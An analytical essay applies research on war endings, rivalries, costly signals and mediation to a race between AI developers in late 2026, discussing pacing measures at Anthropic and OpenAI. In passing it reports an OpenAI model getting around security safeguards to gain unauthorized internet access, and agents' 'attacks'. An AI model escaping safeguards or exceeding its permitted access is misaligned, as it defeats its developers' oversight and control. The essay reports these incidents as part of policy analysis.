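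Weisiger also warns that a war about shifting power can turn into a war about the attacker's character. A state that fears decline attacks and says it had to, because its rival was planning to exploit it later. The rival knows it had no such plan, so it concludes that the excuse is false and that the attacker simply likes aggression. It may then refuse to negotiate with the attacker's government. If a developer broke a pacing agreement out of fear, its competitors could react the same way. They would see a company that breaks its word, and might refuse to make another agreement with it while the same people were in charge.

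### Does peace last longer after a victory?

Research on whether settlements last mostly concerns civil wars, where victory has been far more common than in wars between states. *Civil war termination* (2013) cites a well-known estimate that two thirds of interstate wars end in negotiated settlements and two thirds of civil wars end in victory.

Wagner argued that settlements of civil wars are fragile because each side keeps an organization that could fight again, whereas victory destroys the loser's. Licklider (1995) tested this on 91 civil wars since 1945 and found support only in wars over identity, such as ethnic or religious wars. In those wars, victory was also more likely than settlement to lead to genocide, so a peace may last because the winner has killed or terrorized the people who might have challenged its rule.

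Toft's larger study counted how often civil wars that ended between 1940 and 2002 started again.

| How the war ended | Wars | Started again | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 | 6% |
| Government victory | 48 | 8 | 17% |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 | 22% |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 | 31% |

After controlling for the type of war and the number of deaths, Toft found that a settlement raised the chance of a new war by 27 percentage points compared with all other endings. But only five settlements failed, and if two of those had held, the failure rate would have been 13 percent, almost the same as for victories. Government victories alone were not significantly more stable than other endings.

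Wars that end in settlements may also have been harder to resolve. According to IDOS (2015), a German research institute, civil wars that ended in peace agreements had lasted eight times as long on average as those that ended in victory, and one side rarely wins outright unless it wins within days or months. Comparing victories with settlements therefore partly means comparing short wars with long ones. Letting a war run its course, as some of Toft's predecessors advised, would not necessarily have produced a winner.

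Later studies disagree about whether peace lasts longer after victories than after settlements. Caplan and Hoeffler (2017), in *Why peace endures*, examined 205 periods of peace after civil conflicts that ended from 1990 on, including conflicts with as few as 25 deaths a year. They too found that settlements broke down more often than victories, though they had trouble explaining statistically why any peace lasts. Gromes and Ranft (2021), in *Preventing Civil War Recurrence*, found that peace agreements were as strongly linked to lasting peace as victories were. In *Sustaining Peace After Civil War*, Gromes reports that peace is less stable when the political terms don't match the balance of military power, but doesn't consider the larger dispute resolved. This record is a weak basis for concluding that a fight to the finish is safer than a deal, especially since the quality of the deal matters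 and outside guarantors can improve it.

Caplan and Hoeffler's most useful finding for AI may be that peace was most likely to fail when fighting ended with neither a victory nor an agreement. In these cases, 43 percent of the total, the fighting fell below the level at which researchers count it. An AI race that slowed because money or chips ran short, without any agreement, might be just as likely to resume when they became available again.

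### How an AI race might end

The release of a new model is the nearest thing to a battle in the AI race. Customers and testers soon find out how good the model is, and a company can't fake that for long. Developers know less about one another's unreleased models, although OpenAI revealed something about its own when it published its perplexity scores. Developers also learn about one another from how each behaves toward a possible deal. A company that is alone in calling for a slowdown may appear to be admitting that it is falling behind. The quick endorsements of Amodei's call in September made that admission much less embarrassing.

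Developers probably know enough about their relative strength to work out a rough bargain. But that knowledge goes out of date quickly, and the leader may not keep a bargain after its lead has grown. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that large shifts in relative strength are possible, though it doesn't show that one has happened. If such shifts are possible, Weisiger's results give little reason to expect that more intense competition will bring a settlement closer.

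Racing can also teach developers how dangerous racing is. In Slantchev's model, the two sides know from the start how much harm fighting will do them, but AI developers are still learning this about racing. The attacks by OpenAI's agents, for example, helped to persuade Amodei that the whole industry should slow down. An incident at one company can bring regulation and public anger on all of them, which widens the bargaining range because every developer then has more to gain from a deal. But it doesn't make anyone's promise more credible, and much of the harm falls on outsiders who have no say in whether the race continues.

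Money is a less promising source of restraint. Suppose two equal developers each valued winning at $300 billion, only 1 percent of the $30 trillion market that Anthropic described to investors, and each lost $5 billion a month by racing, a figure invented for this example. The war of attrition would then last 30 months on average. If winning were worth 10 percent of the market, the average would be 25 years. Revenue also prolongs the contest by reducing each developer's losses, and a company that profits while racing has no financial reason to quit.

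A developer that loses money can continue for as long as investors cover the losses. Similarly, Toft suggests that many civil wars ended in the 1990s partly because the United States and the Soviet Union no longer had a reason to arm the two sides. In Angola and Sierra Leone, the loss of arms may have only paused the wars until the fighters found other revenue. If investors lost confidence in AI, the race could slow sharply within months. But they might abandon the weaker companies first, which would help the leader win.

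Victory would mean that a rival could no longer train frontier models, or could never catch up. So far no lead has lasted long enough for that. A merger is a milder form of victory, and OpenAI's 2018 charter promised something close to it, but a merger of two developers would leave the others racing. Wagner argues that victories are stable because the loser's organization is gone. This applies poorly to AI companies, because their researchers can leave and start again elsewhere, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic in 2021.

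Trying for victory is dangerous in itself. Weisiger estimates that states that fought after large shifts in power were far more likely to gamble on risky strategies. A developer that expected to fall behind for good might take a similar gamble by cutting its safety tests short or letting AI models run more of its research unsupervised.

By late 2026 the AI race was not in a mutually hurting stalemate. OpenAI and Anthropic had both accepted costly delays, so there was some pain, but the race was not deadlocked. Capabilities were advancing quickly, at least one company appeared to be winning, and investors were still paying for the chance that it or a rival would win.

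Zartman thought that a recent or approaching catastrophe could also push rivals to negotiate, and this describes the developers' position better. They feared where the race might lead well before they tired of it. Such fear can produce an agreement sooner than exhaustion would, but it can fade if the next few months pass without an incident. To avoid recognizing ripeness only in hindsight, an observer could watch for developers that jointly accept burdensome limits, or that stop telling investors they can win. In early December the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic were still separate decisions, which each company could reverse without asking the other.

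## How long rivalries end, and how rivals show restraint

Two states can settle a war and remain rivals. India and Pakistan have fought at least four wars since 1947, and after each ceasefire they prepared for the next fight. Scholars of rivalry therefore study the whole relationship and ask what makes two states stop treating each other as a main threat. AI developers have a similar problem, because a deal over one model would leave them competing over the next.

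### What ends a rivalry

Diehl and Goertz (2000), in *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, called a rivalry enduring if two states had at least six militarized disputes over at least 20 years. In a militarized dispute, a state threatens, displays or uses force. They found 63 enduring rivalries between 1816 and 1992. Most became hostile early and stayed hostile for decades. Most of those that ended did so in the years after a political shock, such as a world war, a sudden change in the balance of power or a civil war in one of the two states. Diehl and Goertz considered a shock almost necessary for ending a rivalry but far from sufficient, since many rivalries survived one.

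This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because shocks were so common in those two centuries that many rivalries would have ended within a few years of one by coincidence. *Integrating and Testing Models of Rivalry Duration* (Bennett 1998) compared several explanations for how long rivalries last in one statistical analysis. It dated the end of a rivalry to when the two states settled their dispute or gave up their claims, because a quiet decade may be only a lull. It found that rivalries tended to end sooner when both states were democracies and when the disputed issue was less important to them.

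Neither study explains how leaders who distrust each other get from a shock to a settlement. Rasler, Thompson and Ganguly (2013) tried to explain this in *How Rivalries End*, using case studies of ten rivalries, including that of India and Pakistan and several between Israel and its neighbors. In their account, a shock matters only if it changes what leaders expect from their rival. One side then has to offer something, the other has to reciprocate, and both have to keep reinforcing the change or the old expectations return. Egypt and Israel went through each of these steps. After the 1973 war, President Sadat concluded that Egypt could not recover the Sinai by force. He flew to Jerusalem in 1977, the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979, and Israel completed its withdrawal from the Sinai in 1982.

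Kupchan's *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010) examines the first offer more closely, using about twenty cases from the thirteenth century onwards. The state that makes the offer typically faces more threats than it can handle and wants to remove one. In 1896, Britain was worried about rivals closer to home and gave in to an American demand to submit a border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration. It later accepted that the United States alone would control a canal across Central America. Kupchan found that trade usually grew after political reconciliation and did not cause it, and that autocracies could also make lasting peace.

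Both books draw on rivalries whose endings were already known, so they are more useful for describing how rivalries end than for predicting when one will. Still, the AI race has had something like the first two steps. The attacks by OpenAI's agents were a shock, and they changed what Amodei expected from the race. The next steps depend on whether developers can tell a sincere offer from a trick.

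### When a gesture is convincing

Andrew Kydd studied this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his model, a party is trustworthy if it would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it. Untrustworthy parties will also claim to be trustworthy, but a gesture distinguishes the two types if it requires a sacrifice that only a trustworthy party would make.

Suppose a state could withdraw a tank force from its border. A trustworthy state would lose only the tanks' defensive value, which is 2. An untrustworthy state would also lose the opportunity to attack its neighbor, worth another 9, for a total loss of 11. If the withdrawal convinces the neighbor to relax, a trustworthy state gains 6, while an untrustworthy one gains 10 because it can take advantage of the neighbor.

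| Withdrawal | Cost if trustworthy | Cost if untrustworthy | Who would do it, if the neighbor believed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the force | 1 | 5.5 | Both |
| The whole force | 2 | 11 | Only a trustworthy state |
| Four such forces | 8 | 44 | Neither |

Suppose the neighbor thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the state is trustworthy, and will relax only if that chance rises above 50 percent. Withdrawing half the force leaves the chance at 40 percent, because an untrustworthy state would be as willing to do it as a trustworthy one. Withdrawing the whole force raises the chance to 100 percent. In this example, a gesture works if it is between about 0.9 and 3 times the size of the force.

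The sacrifice must also be greater for an untrustworthy state than for a trustworthy one. If a state just burned money, it would have to burn more than 10 to rule out a trick, but a trustworthy state wouldn't burn more than 6. A smaller sacrifice can therefore be more convincing than a huge one if it gives up what a cheat would want to keep.

In Kydd's full model, neither side is sure the other is trustworthy, so a side that makes a gesture also risks being exploited. This is another reason a trustworthy side may refuse to make a very large gesture.

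### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd used the end of the Cold War to test the model. Mikhail Gorbachev's first large gesture, a halt to Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985, failed. He invited the United States to stop too, but the Reagan administration dismissed the halt as propaganda, pointing out that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests, and kept testing. The Soviets resumed testing after about eighteen months. American suspicion was reasonable by Kydd's logic, because a hostile government could also have paused testing without losing much.

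Gorbachev's later concessions were harder to fake. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, which allowed each side to inspect the other's missile sites, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In February 1988 he announced that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and a year later they had gone. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The withdrawal included units trained to cross rivers under attack, which an army would need to invade Western Europe but could mostly do without in defense.

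These steps persuaded Western leaders gradually. In Moscow in May 1988, Reagan said his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another era. But in January 1989 the new national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said the Cold War was not over, and the Bush administration spent months reviewing its policy. In May, Bush proposed equal limits on American and Soviet troops in Europe. Many of the remaining doubts disappeared only later that year, when Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

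Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that economic decline explains the Soviet retreat better than new ideas or trust do. Soviet growth had been slowing for decades, the armed forces consumed a far larger share of output than America's did, and the country was cut off from the international production networks that were making its rivals richer. These problems would have put any Soviet leader under pressure to cut back.

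If so, the concessions were weaker signals than they seemed. In the tank example, suppose withdrawing the tanks also saves 3 in upkeep. An untrustworthy state would then lose 8 rather than 11 by withdrawing them, and it would still gain 10 by fooling its neighbor. Both kinds of state would withdraw, so the neighbor would learn nothing from the withdrawal.

Economic decline explains why the Soviet Union had to save money, but it explains less well why Gorbachev made the particular concessions he did. Destroying the missiles saved relatively little, and a poor but aggressive government could have cut other units before those it needed for an invasion. Poverty did not dictate a single policy either, since North Korea is poor and has kept a huge army. The hard-liners who tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991 governed the same economy and wanted a different policy. The two explanations are compatible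 if the shock of decline made Soviet leaders reconsider their policy and their choice of concessions persuaded the West. Decline also reassured Western governments whether or not they trusted Soviet leaders, because a weaker Soviet Union could do less harm.

### Promises not to exploit a decisive lead

A rising power can't offer that second kind of reassurance. It has to convince others of how it will behave once they can no longer punish it. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers this problem for the United States. AI might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in every field of power indefinitely. If other countries expected it to use this advantage to destroy their independence, they might attack first.

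The paper divides costly signals into four kinds, according to when the sender pays and whether keeping the promise saves it anything.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Example between states | Possible equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would enforce | A published pledge to customers and staff |
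| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | Delaying a training run |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | Keeping researchers on safety work |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets that a third party holds in escrow | Chips that an outsider can seize |

Sunk costs and installment costs fail for the same reason that burning money did in the example of the tanks. Suppose that a preventive war would cost each side 20, and that exploiting a decisive lead is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and then gain the 100. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one.

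Tied hands and reducible costs can work without revealing what the government is like. If the penalty for breaking a promise is at least 100, even an aggressive government will keep it. A penalty that large is hard to find. *Demonstrating Restraint* doubts that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. Other states could do little to punish a country that no longer needed them. Money in escrow might look trivial once AI had made the economy much larger. One proposal is to house American chips in a country outside US control. The United States could use them remotely but would risk losing them if it broke its word, though a sufficiently powerful United States might take them back.

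Intentions can also change, because governments lose elections and power may corrupt the people who hold it. Suppose the other country counts losing its independence as a loss of 100 and war still as a loss of 20. It will then attack if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive before gaining its lead, however sincere that government is today.

The most ambitious alternative is a "foreclosure guarantee", which would make exploitation impossible instead of unattractive. For example, AI models might reliably refuse to help with it, or weapons might be able to fire only after an enemy attack. Nobody knows how to make models refuse that reliably. Adversaries would also have to check that no secret models existed and that the restricted models weren't helping to build unrestricted successors.

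The paper concludes that the United States would find it hard to make a credible promise not to exploit a decisive lead if other countries are sure that it will get one and wants to use it. The prospects are better, it argues, in the more likely case that they are unsure of both. Several weak measures together might then reduce their fear enough that war no longer seems worth the risk, and the reassurance would need to last only until they caught up. This is plausible, but a country whose lead is growing quickly has reason to offer assurances early, because others may soon become sure, and the assurances may then no longer be enough.

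### Anthropic's measures in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced measures to slow its own development. It had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and alignment work weren't ready. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

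In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives its median estimates:

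| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid AI progress | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants legislators to require | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

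The shorter wait has the larger effect because it recurs. Each new AI model starts helping to build its successor later, so the delays add up. The pretraining delay happens only once, and other research continues during it. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. The estimates for the waiting periods are medians of very wide ranges, and the one for the longer wait generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Six weeks may still matter a lot commercially, since a company can lose customers to a rival that releases its next model first.

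### Could a less careful company have done the same?

Anthropic's pretraining delay is evidence of wealth as well as care, because a careful company that was short of money might have been unable to do the same. Even a careless company with Anthropic's money could probably have afforded it. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and the models it already sold remained available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Its shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, so investors evidently weren't alarmed. The rise doesn't prove that the delay was free, because rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had also circulated that weekend.

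A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised a doubt like the Reagan administration's about the Soviet test moratorium. The commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that somebody inside would expose such a pretense. The embedded evaluators could settle the question more reliably if Anthropic let them publish its original schedule.

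Moving staff is a better signal. The company loses those researchers' other work every month, and that loss would matter more to a company that cared only about speed than to a careful one. But some of the work also serves ordinary self-interest. 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), a Chinese technology report, reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Any company with valuable secrets would want to fix such problems, whatever it thought about the dangers of AI.

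The pause in releases is the most ambiguous step. Anthropic gives up revenue and protects the public from misuse, but it can still use an unreleased model internally. Rivals also learn less about its progress, which would also happen if Anthropic were preparing a breakout.

The 14-day wait has the best design. It comes closest to withdrawing tanks, because it gives up the immediate use of each model to build the next, which a company bent on racing would especially want. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), Amodei argued that even two weeks would prevent the tightest form of recursive self-improvement and give people time to study a model first. But a careless company that wants to look responsible may accept a wait that short, and Anthropic can end the experiment at any time. A 60-day wait that evaluators could confirm would be much more convincing.

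Anthropic's record doesn't settle whether rivals can trust it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. In February it also withdrew its promise to pause, and it now has public shareholders to satisfy. Even a rival that fully believed Amodei would have to wonder whether Anthropic would want the same things in a year.

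Lifland wants American developers to make a much larger gesture by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious about an international deal. Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable". In Kydd's terms, Anthropic may have chosen a gesture too small to prove much, and a full pause might be too large for even a trustworthy company to risk alone.

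### Did any rival reciprocate?

OpenAI had slowed down before Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It was also using roughly 20 percent as much computing power to monitor models as it used to run them. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which one of its models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet.

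OpenAI's delays can't have been a response to measures that Anthropic announced later. They are also weaker evidence of OpenAI's intentions, because even a careless company has to act when its models escape its control. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. But OpenAI's troubles reduced the competitive disadvantage of slowing down, since Anthropic's closest competitor had already lost time.

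OpenAI responded within hours on November 30. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits but, as Constantin points out, didn't say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that crossed it. They did not announce a waiting period of their own or a further training delay to match Anthropic's. By early December no other rival was known to have done so either, though a few days is little time to change a training schedule.

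The clearest reciprocal step came when OpenAI published perplexity scores and Anthropic responded by publishing its own. Neither company gave up much, but each learned slightly more about the other, and small exchanges like this can come before larger ones.

During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood recommended a more deliberate approach in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A state should announce a modest concession in advance, carry it out on schedule and openly invite the other side to respond, then make a larger concession if it does. Anthropic could do this, for instance, by offering to extend its waiting period from 14 days to 30 if OpenAI and Google adopted the same rule and let evaluators confirm it. If they refused, Anthropic would have risked little and would learn something about how much they wanted to slow down.

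## What mediators can and cannot do

A mediator is an outsider who helps the parties to a dispute reach an agreement that they remain free to refuse. A developer could, for example, ask a mediator to find out whether its rivals would match a concession. Mediators carry messages, supply information that the parties lack, propose terms, and sometimes add rewards or threats. Carrying messages and supplying information can help when the obstacle is private information. A commitment problem usually requires more, either terms that reduce the coming shift in power or an outsider who keeps the deal worth honoring.

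Third parties mediated 30 percent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46 percent of those from 1990 on, according to figures cited in *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015). Most often they only helped the two sides communicate, presumably because few outsiders are powerful enough to do more.

### Why a go-between may add nothing

*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) starts from a simple dispute. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.4 and lose 10 by fighting. A tough B would also lose 10 by fighting, while a reluctant B would lose 50, and A thinks the two types are equally likely. War is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to a tough B, so A can keep at most 50 without risking a fight. War is worth only 10 to a reluctant B, which would let A keep 90. If A demands 90, it gets either 90 or a war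 worth 30, for an average of 60. This is better than a safe 50, so A demands 90 and accepts an even chance of war.

B can't prevent this by talking. A reluctant B gets 10 if it admits it is reluctant and 50 if A believes it is tough, so every B claims to be tough and A learns nothing. A mediator faces the same problem. If B expects the mediator to pass on what it hears, a reluctant B will lie to the mediator too. B may tell the truth if it trusts the mediator to keep it secret, but then A never hears it.

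Fey and Ramsay proved that, in a broad class of crises, a mediator who knows only what the parties say can achieve nothing that they couldn't achieve by talking directly. This is true whatever the mediator wants and however many times it goes back and forth between them. The proof assumes that the parties are uncertain about each other's costs of fighting, that the mediator can't check their claims or change their incentives, and that either side can still choose war. An earlier study of 688 disputes between states had found that mediation promotes peaceful settlement. Fey and Ramsay reanalyzed the same data and found no significant effect from mediators who only passed information along and had no independent source.

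A mediator with its own source of information can do more. In 1990 the American envoy Robert Gates told Indian and Pakistani leaders that US intelligence and war games implied neither country would gain from a war between them.

### Whose side the mediator is on

Suppose the mediator has its own intelligence about B that is right 80 percent of the time. If the mediator tells A that B is reluctant, A will demand 90, and there is a 20 percent chance of war even when the mediator is honest. If the mediator says B is tough, A will demand 50 and there will be no war. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore always say B is tough, and A will ignore the warning because it can foresee this.

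*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) contradicts the usual advice that mediators should be neutral, arguing that a mediator who shares A's interests has a reason to be honest with A. If the mediator's intelligence indicates that B is reluctant, demanding 90 is worth 78 to A on average, so the mediator will tell A that B is reluctant. If it indicates that B is tough, demanding 90 is worth only 42, so the mediator will advise A to settle for 50. A can believe both messages, and the chance of war falls from 50 percent to 10 percent. But a mediator who wants A to win more than A does will say that B is bluffing even when it isn't.

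In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent a warning to Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with the British, and Galtieri didn't believe it. In 1999 Russian officials were warning Serbia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously when Russia's envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes the difference to Russia's sympathy for Serbia, but acknowledges a rival account in which the threat of invasion mattered little. Mediators in Russia's position are rare because an outsider close to one side seldom knows much about the other.

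Kydd returned to the subject in a 2006 article about trust, this time asking whether B would keep a deal rather than how hard it would fight. A mediator who just wants a deal would vouch for anybody, and one devoted to B would always vouch for B. The most believable mediator on this question favors neither side much, but would rather see no deal than see one side cheat the other. Having a reputation for honesty to protect also makes a mediator more believable.

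### How a discreet mediator can help

In the model of Hörner and colleagues, a mediator with no information of its own still reduces the risk of war. It can do so because what each side hides is its strength, which affects what war is worth to its rival as well as to itself.

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, war would destroy a fifth of it, and each side is strong with probability 0.4. If both are strong or both are weak, each gets 40 from war. If only one is strong, it gets 60 and the weak side gets 20. A strong side would therefore reject an even split if it knew that its rival was weak, but accept one if it knew that its rival was strong. The mediator meets each side alone, asks how strong it is, and follows a rule that both sides know.

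| What the two sides report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 60–40 three times in four, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 three times in eight, otherwise quits, and they fight |

A strong side that is offered half can't tell whether its rival is weak or strong. With these numbers both are equally likely, so war is worth 50 to it on average and it has no reason to refuse the offer. A weak side also risks less by admitting it is weak, since its rival won't always find out. War breaks out 10 percent of the time. If the two sides honestly told each other their strength instead, a strong side would always insist on 60 from a weak one. Weak sides would then be more tempted to lie, and war would have to break out about 13 percent of the time to deter them.

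Hörner and colleagues found that such a mediator prevents as many wars as an arbitrator with the power to impose its decisions. But the mediator has to be willing to quit. If it always looked for one more compromise, weak sides could safely claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues concede that mediation may be no better than direct talks if the mediator can't commit to quitting.

### Why a messenger can't bind anyone's future

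In all of these models, the danger comes from what one side doesn't know. In the earlier example of shifting power, the declining side knows everything and fights anyway. A mediator could accurately relay the rising side's promise of fair treatment and truthfully vouch that the rising side means it. The declining side would still prefer war to waiting, because the promise will not bind the rising side once it is stronger.

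A mediator could help by proposing better terms, such as a more gradual shift in power or a requirement that the rising side give up some of the strength it expects to gain. But the mediator contributes only the idea, and the rising side still has to make a real concession.

A rich or powerful mediator could also pay the declining side enough to make waiting worthwhile, or threaten to punish the rising side for breaking the deal. The mediator would have to keep paying or threatening for as long as the declining side remained weak. If it lost interest after a few years, the declining side would already have given up its best chance to fight.

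### Does mediated peace last?

Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, looked for this pattern in international crises between 1918 and 2001. Mediation helped the parties reach a settlement, but as the mediator's influence faded and the parties' demands changed, the settlement proved less durable than one they would have reached on their own. Pospieszna and Schneider (2011) summarize the result as a lower risk of renewed conflict in the first few years and a higher risk later. The style of mediation also seems to matter. Using crises from the same period, Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, found that rewards and threats did most to produce formal agreements, while helping the parties communicate did most to reduce tension afterwards.

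Ruhe and Volg (2021) reanalyzed the evidence in *Sticks and carrots for peace* and disagreed. They found that peace was more stable after heavy-handed mediation than after none, although the advantage faded and was no longer statistically significant after several years. Lighter mediation made no apparent difference. Beardsley accepted in a reply, *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, that lighter mediation had done less good than the original analysis suggested, but maintained that almost all the other findings stood.

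Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. Suppose 2 percent of surviving mediated settlements break down in each of the first five years and 8 percent in each year after that, while unmediated ones break down at a steady 5 percent a year. After five years, 90 percent of mediated settlements and 77 percent of unmediated ones survive. After ten years, about 60 percent of each survive. Ruhe and Volg would stress that mediation has done no net harm by then, while Beardsley would stress that the remaining mediated settlements are now more likely to fail each year than the unmediated ones. For a pacing agreement that has to last only a year or two, the failure rate in the first five years is the one that matters.

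*Making and Keeping Peace* (Werner and Yuen 2005) found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail if they resulted from outside pressure. They were more likely to last if one side had consistently won the war's battles, because both sides could then see what terms a new war would bring. The paper concludes that getting the terms right may matter more than any rewards or penalties written into the agreement. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina 2020) compared similar ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 and found that the kind of pressure matters. Ceasefires reached under diplomatic pressure were more likely to break down, those reached under military pressure lasted longer, and economic pressure made no lasting difference. An outsider who gives up a lot to end a war may also be more likely to stay involved.

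Agreements reached under outside pressure can fail badly, as Rwanda's did. In 1993 outsiders pushed the government and the rebels into the Arusha Accords and promised a peacekeeping force. According to *Using the Right Tool for the Job* (Beardsley 2013), the force arrived late and was weaker than expected, which gave extremist militias the opening that led to the genocide of 1994. By contrast, Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, could neither threaten nor reward either side when he mediated between Indonesia and the rebels of Aceh. The 2004 tsunami and Indonesia's military gains had already made both sides readier to settle, and Ahtisaari helped them find terms that might last. Mediators can also reduce the risk of failure by staying involved after an agreement is signed. Chen, Lyu and Flint (2024) studied agreements signed after civil wars between 1989 and 2011 and found that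 peace was more likely to last when mediators helped carry out an agreement as well as design it.

### Which disputes get a mediator

All of these comparisons share a weakness, which is that mediators are not assigned at random. If they mostly go to the hardest conflicts, mediation will look less effective than it is. But adversaries can also refuse a mediator, and they may accept one mainly when they are nearly ready to settle, which would make mediation look more effective than it is. Beardsley (2006), in *Politics by Means Other than War*, found that parties do accept mediation when they are close to settling, but also that some accept it in order to stall.

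President Carter gets much of the credit for the Camp David Accords of 1978, but Sadat had already flown to Jerusalem, and both governments had reason not to embarrass the United States. Almost every mediator failed in Congo's war of 1998 to 2002, but seven states and several rebel groups were fighting, so it would be unfair to call the mediators useless. After adjusting for which crises received mediation, Beardsley found that mediation promoted peaceful settlement, most of all when well-resourced mediators used every means they had and neither side was stalling.

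Using talks to stall has probably become easier. *Words of War*, a study of wars between states since 1823, found that belligerents negotiated on 11 percent of war-days in wars before 1945 and 28 percent in later wars, when outsiders were much readier to call for talks. Across the whole period, 137 rounds of talks collapsed and 52 ended a war. Talks led by outsiders were much weaker predictors of peace than talks the belligerents started themselves.

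### Who could mediate between AI developers

None of the following candidates had brokered a limit on the speed of AI development by early December 2026, but most had done something a mediator does.

| Candidate | What it did in 2025 or 2026 | What it could supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Assessed Anthropic's rate of progress from inside | Information that doesn't depend on the company's word | Needs the company's permission to enter and publish |
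| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Arranged for members to share information about threats and vulnerabilities | A confidential channel and draft terms | Knows mostly what its members tell it |
| US government | Signed the White House Accord with six companies | Terms, rewards and threats | May change its policy |
| Singapore | Hosted a conference at which American and Chinese researchers agreed on safety research priorities | A meeting place, messages and proposals | Little power over either country |
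| United Nations | Set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments | Assessments that many countries accept | No access to developers' secrets |

How much a discreet mediator could do depends on what the developers are hiding from each other. If OpenAI doesn't know how badly Anthropic wants to win, Fey and Ramsay's result applies, and the Frontier Model Forum could achieve little more than the companies could by talking directly. If OpenAI doesn't know how good Anthropic's unreleased AI systems are, the situation is closer to the model of Hörner and colleagues. An evaluator working inside both companies could then propose a limit without telling either one how far ahead or behind it is. Unlike the mediator in that model, the evaluator could test the systems instead of relying on what the companies report. But it would need to be ready to announce that the talks had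 failed, which is awkward for an organization that either company can dismiss.

An evaluator that wants above all to slow AI down has a reason to tell each company that its rival will walk out unless the rival gets better terms, and to overlook a small breach if reporting it might end the agreement. Companies that understand this will discount what the evaluator tells them. One piece of evidence in METR's favor is that it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the August risk report while depending on Anthropic for access.

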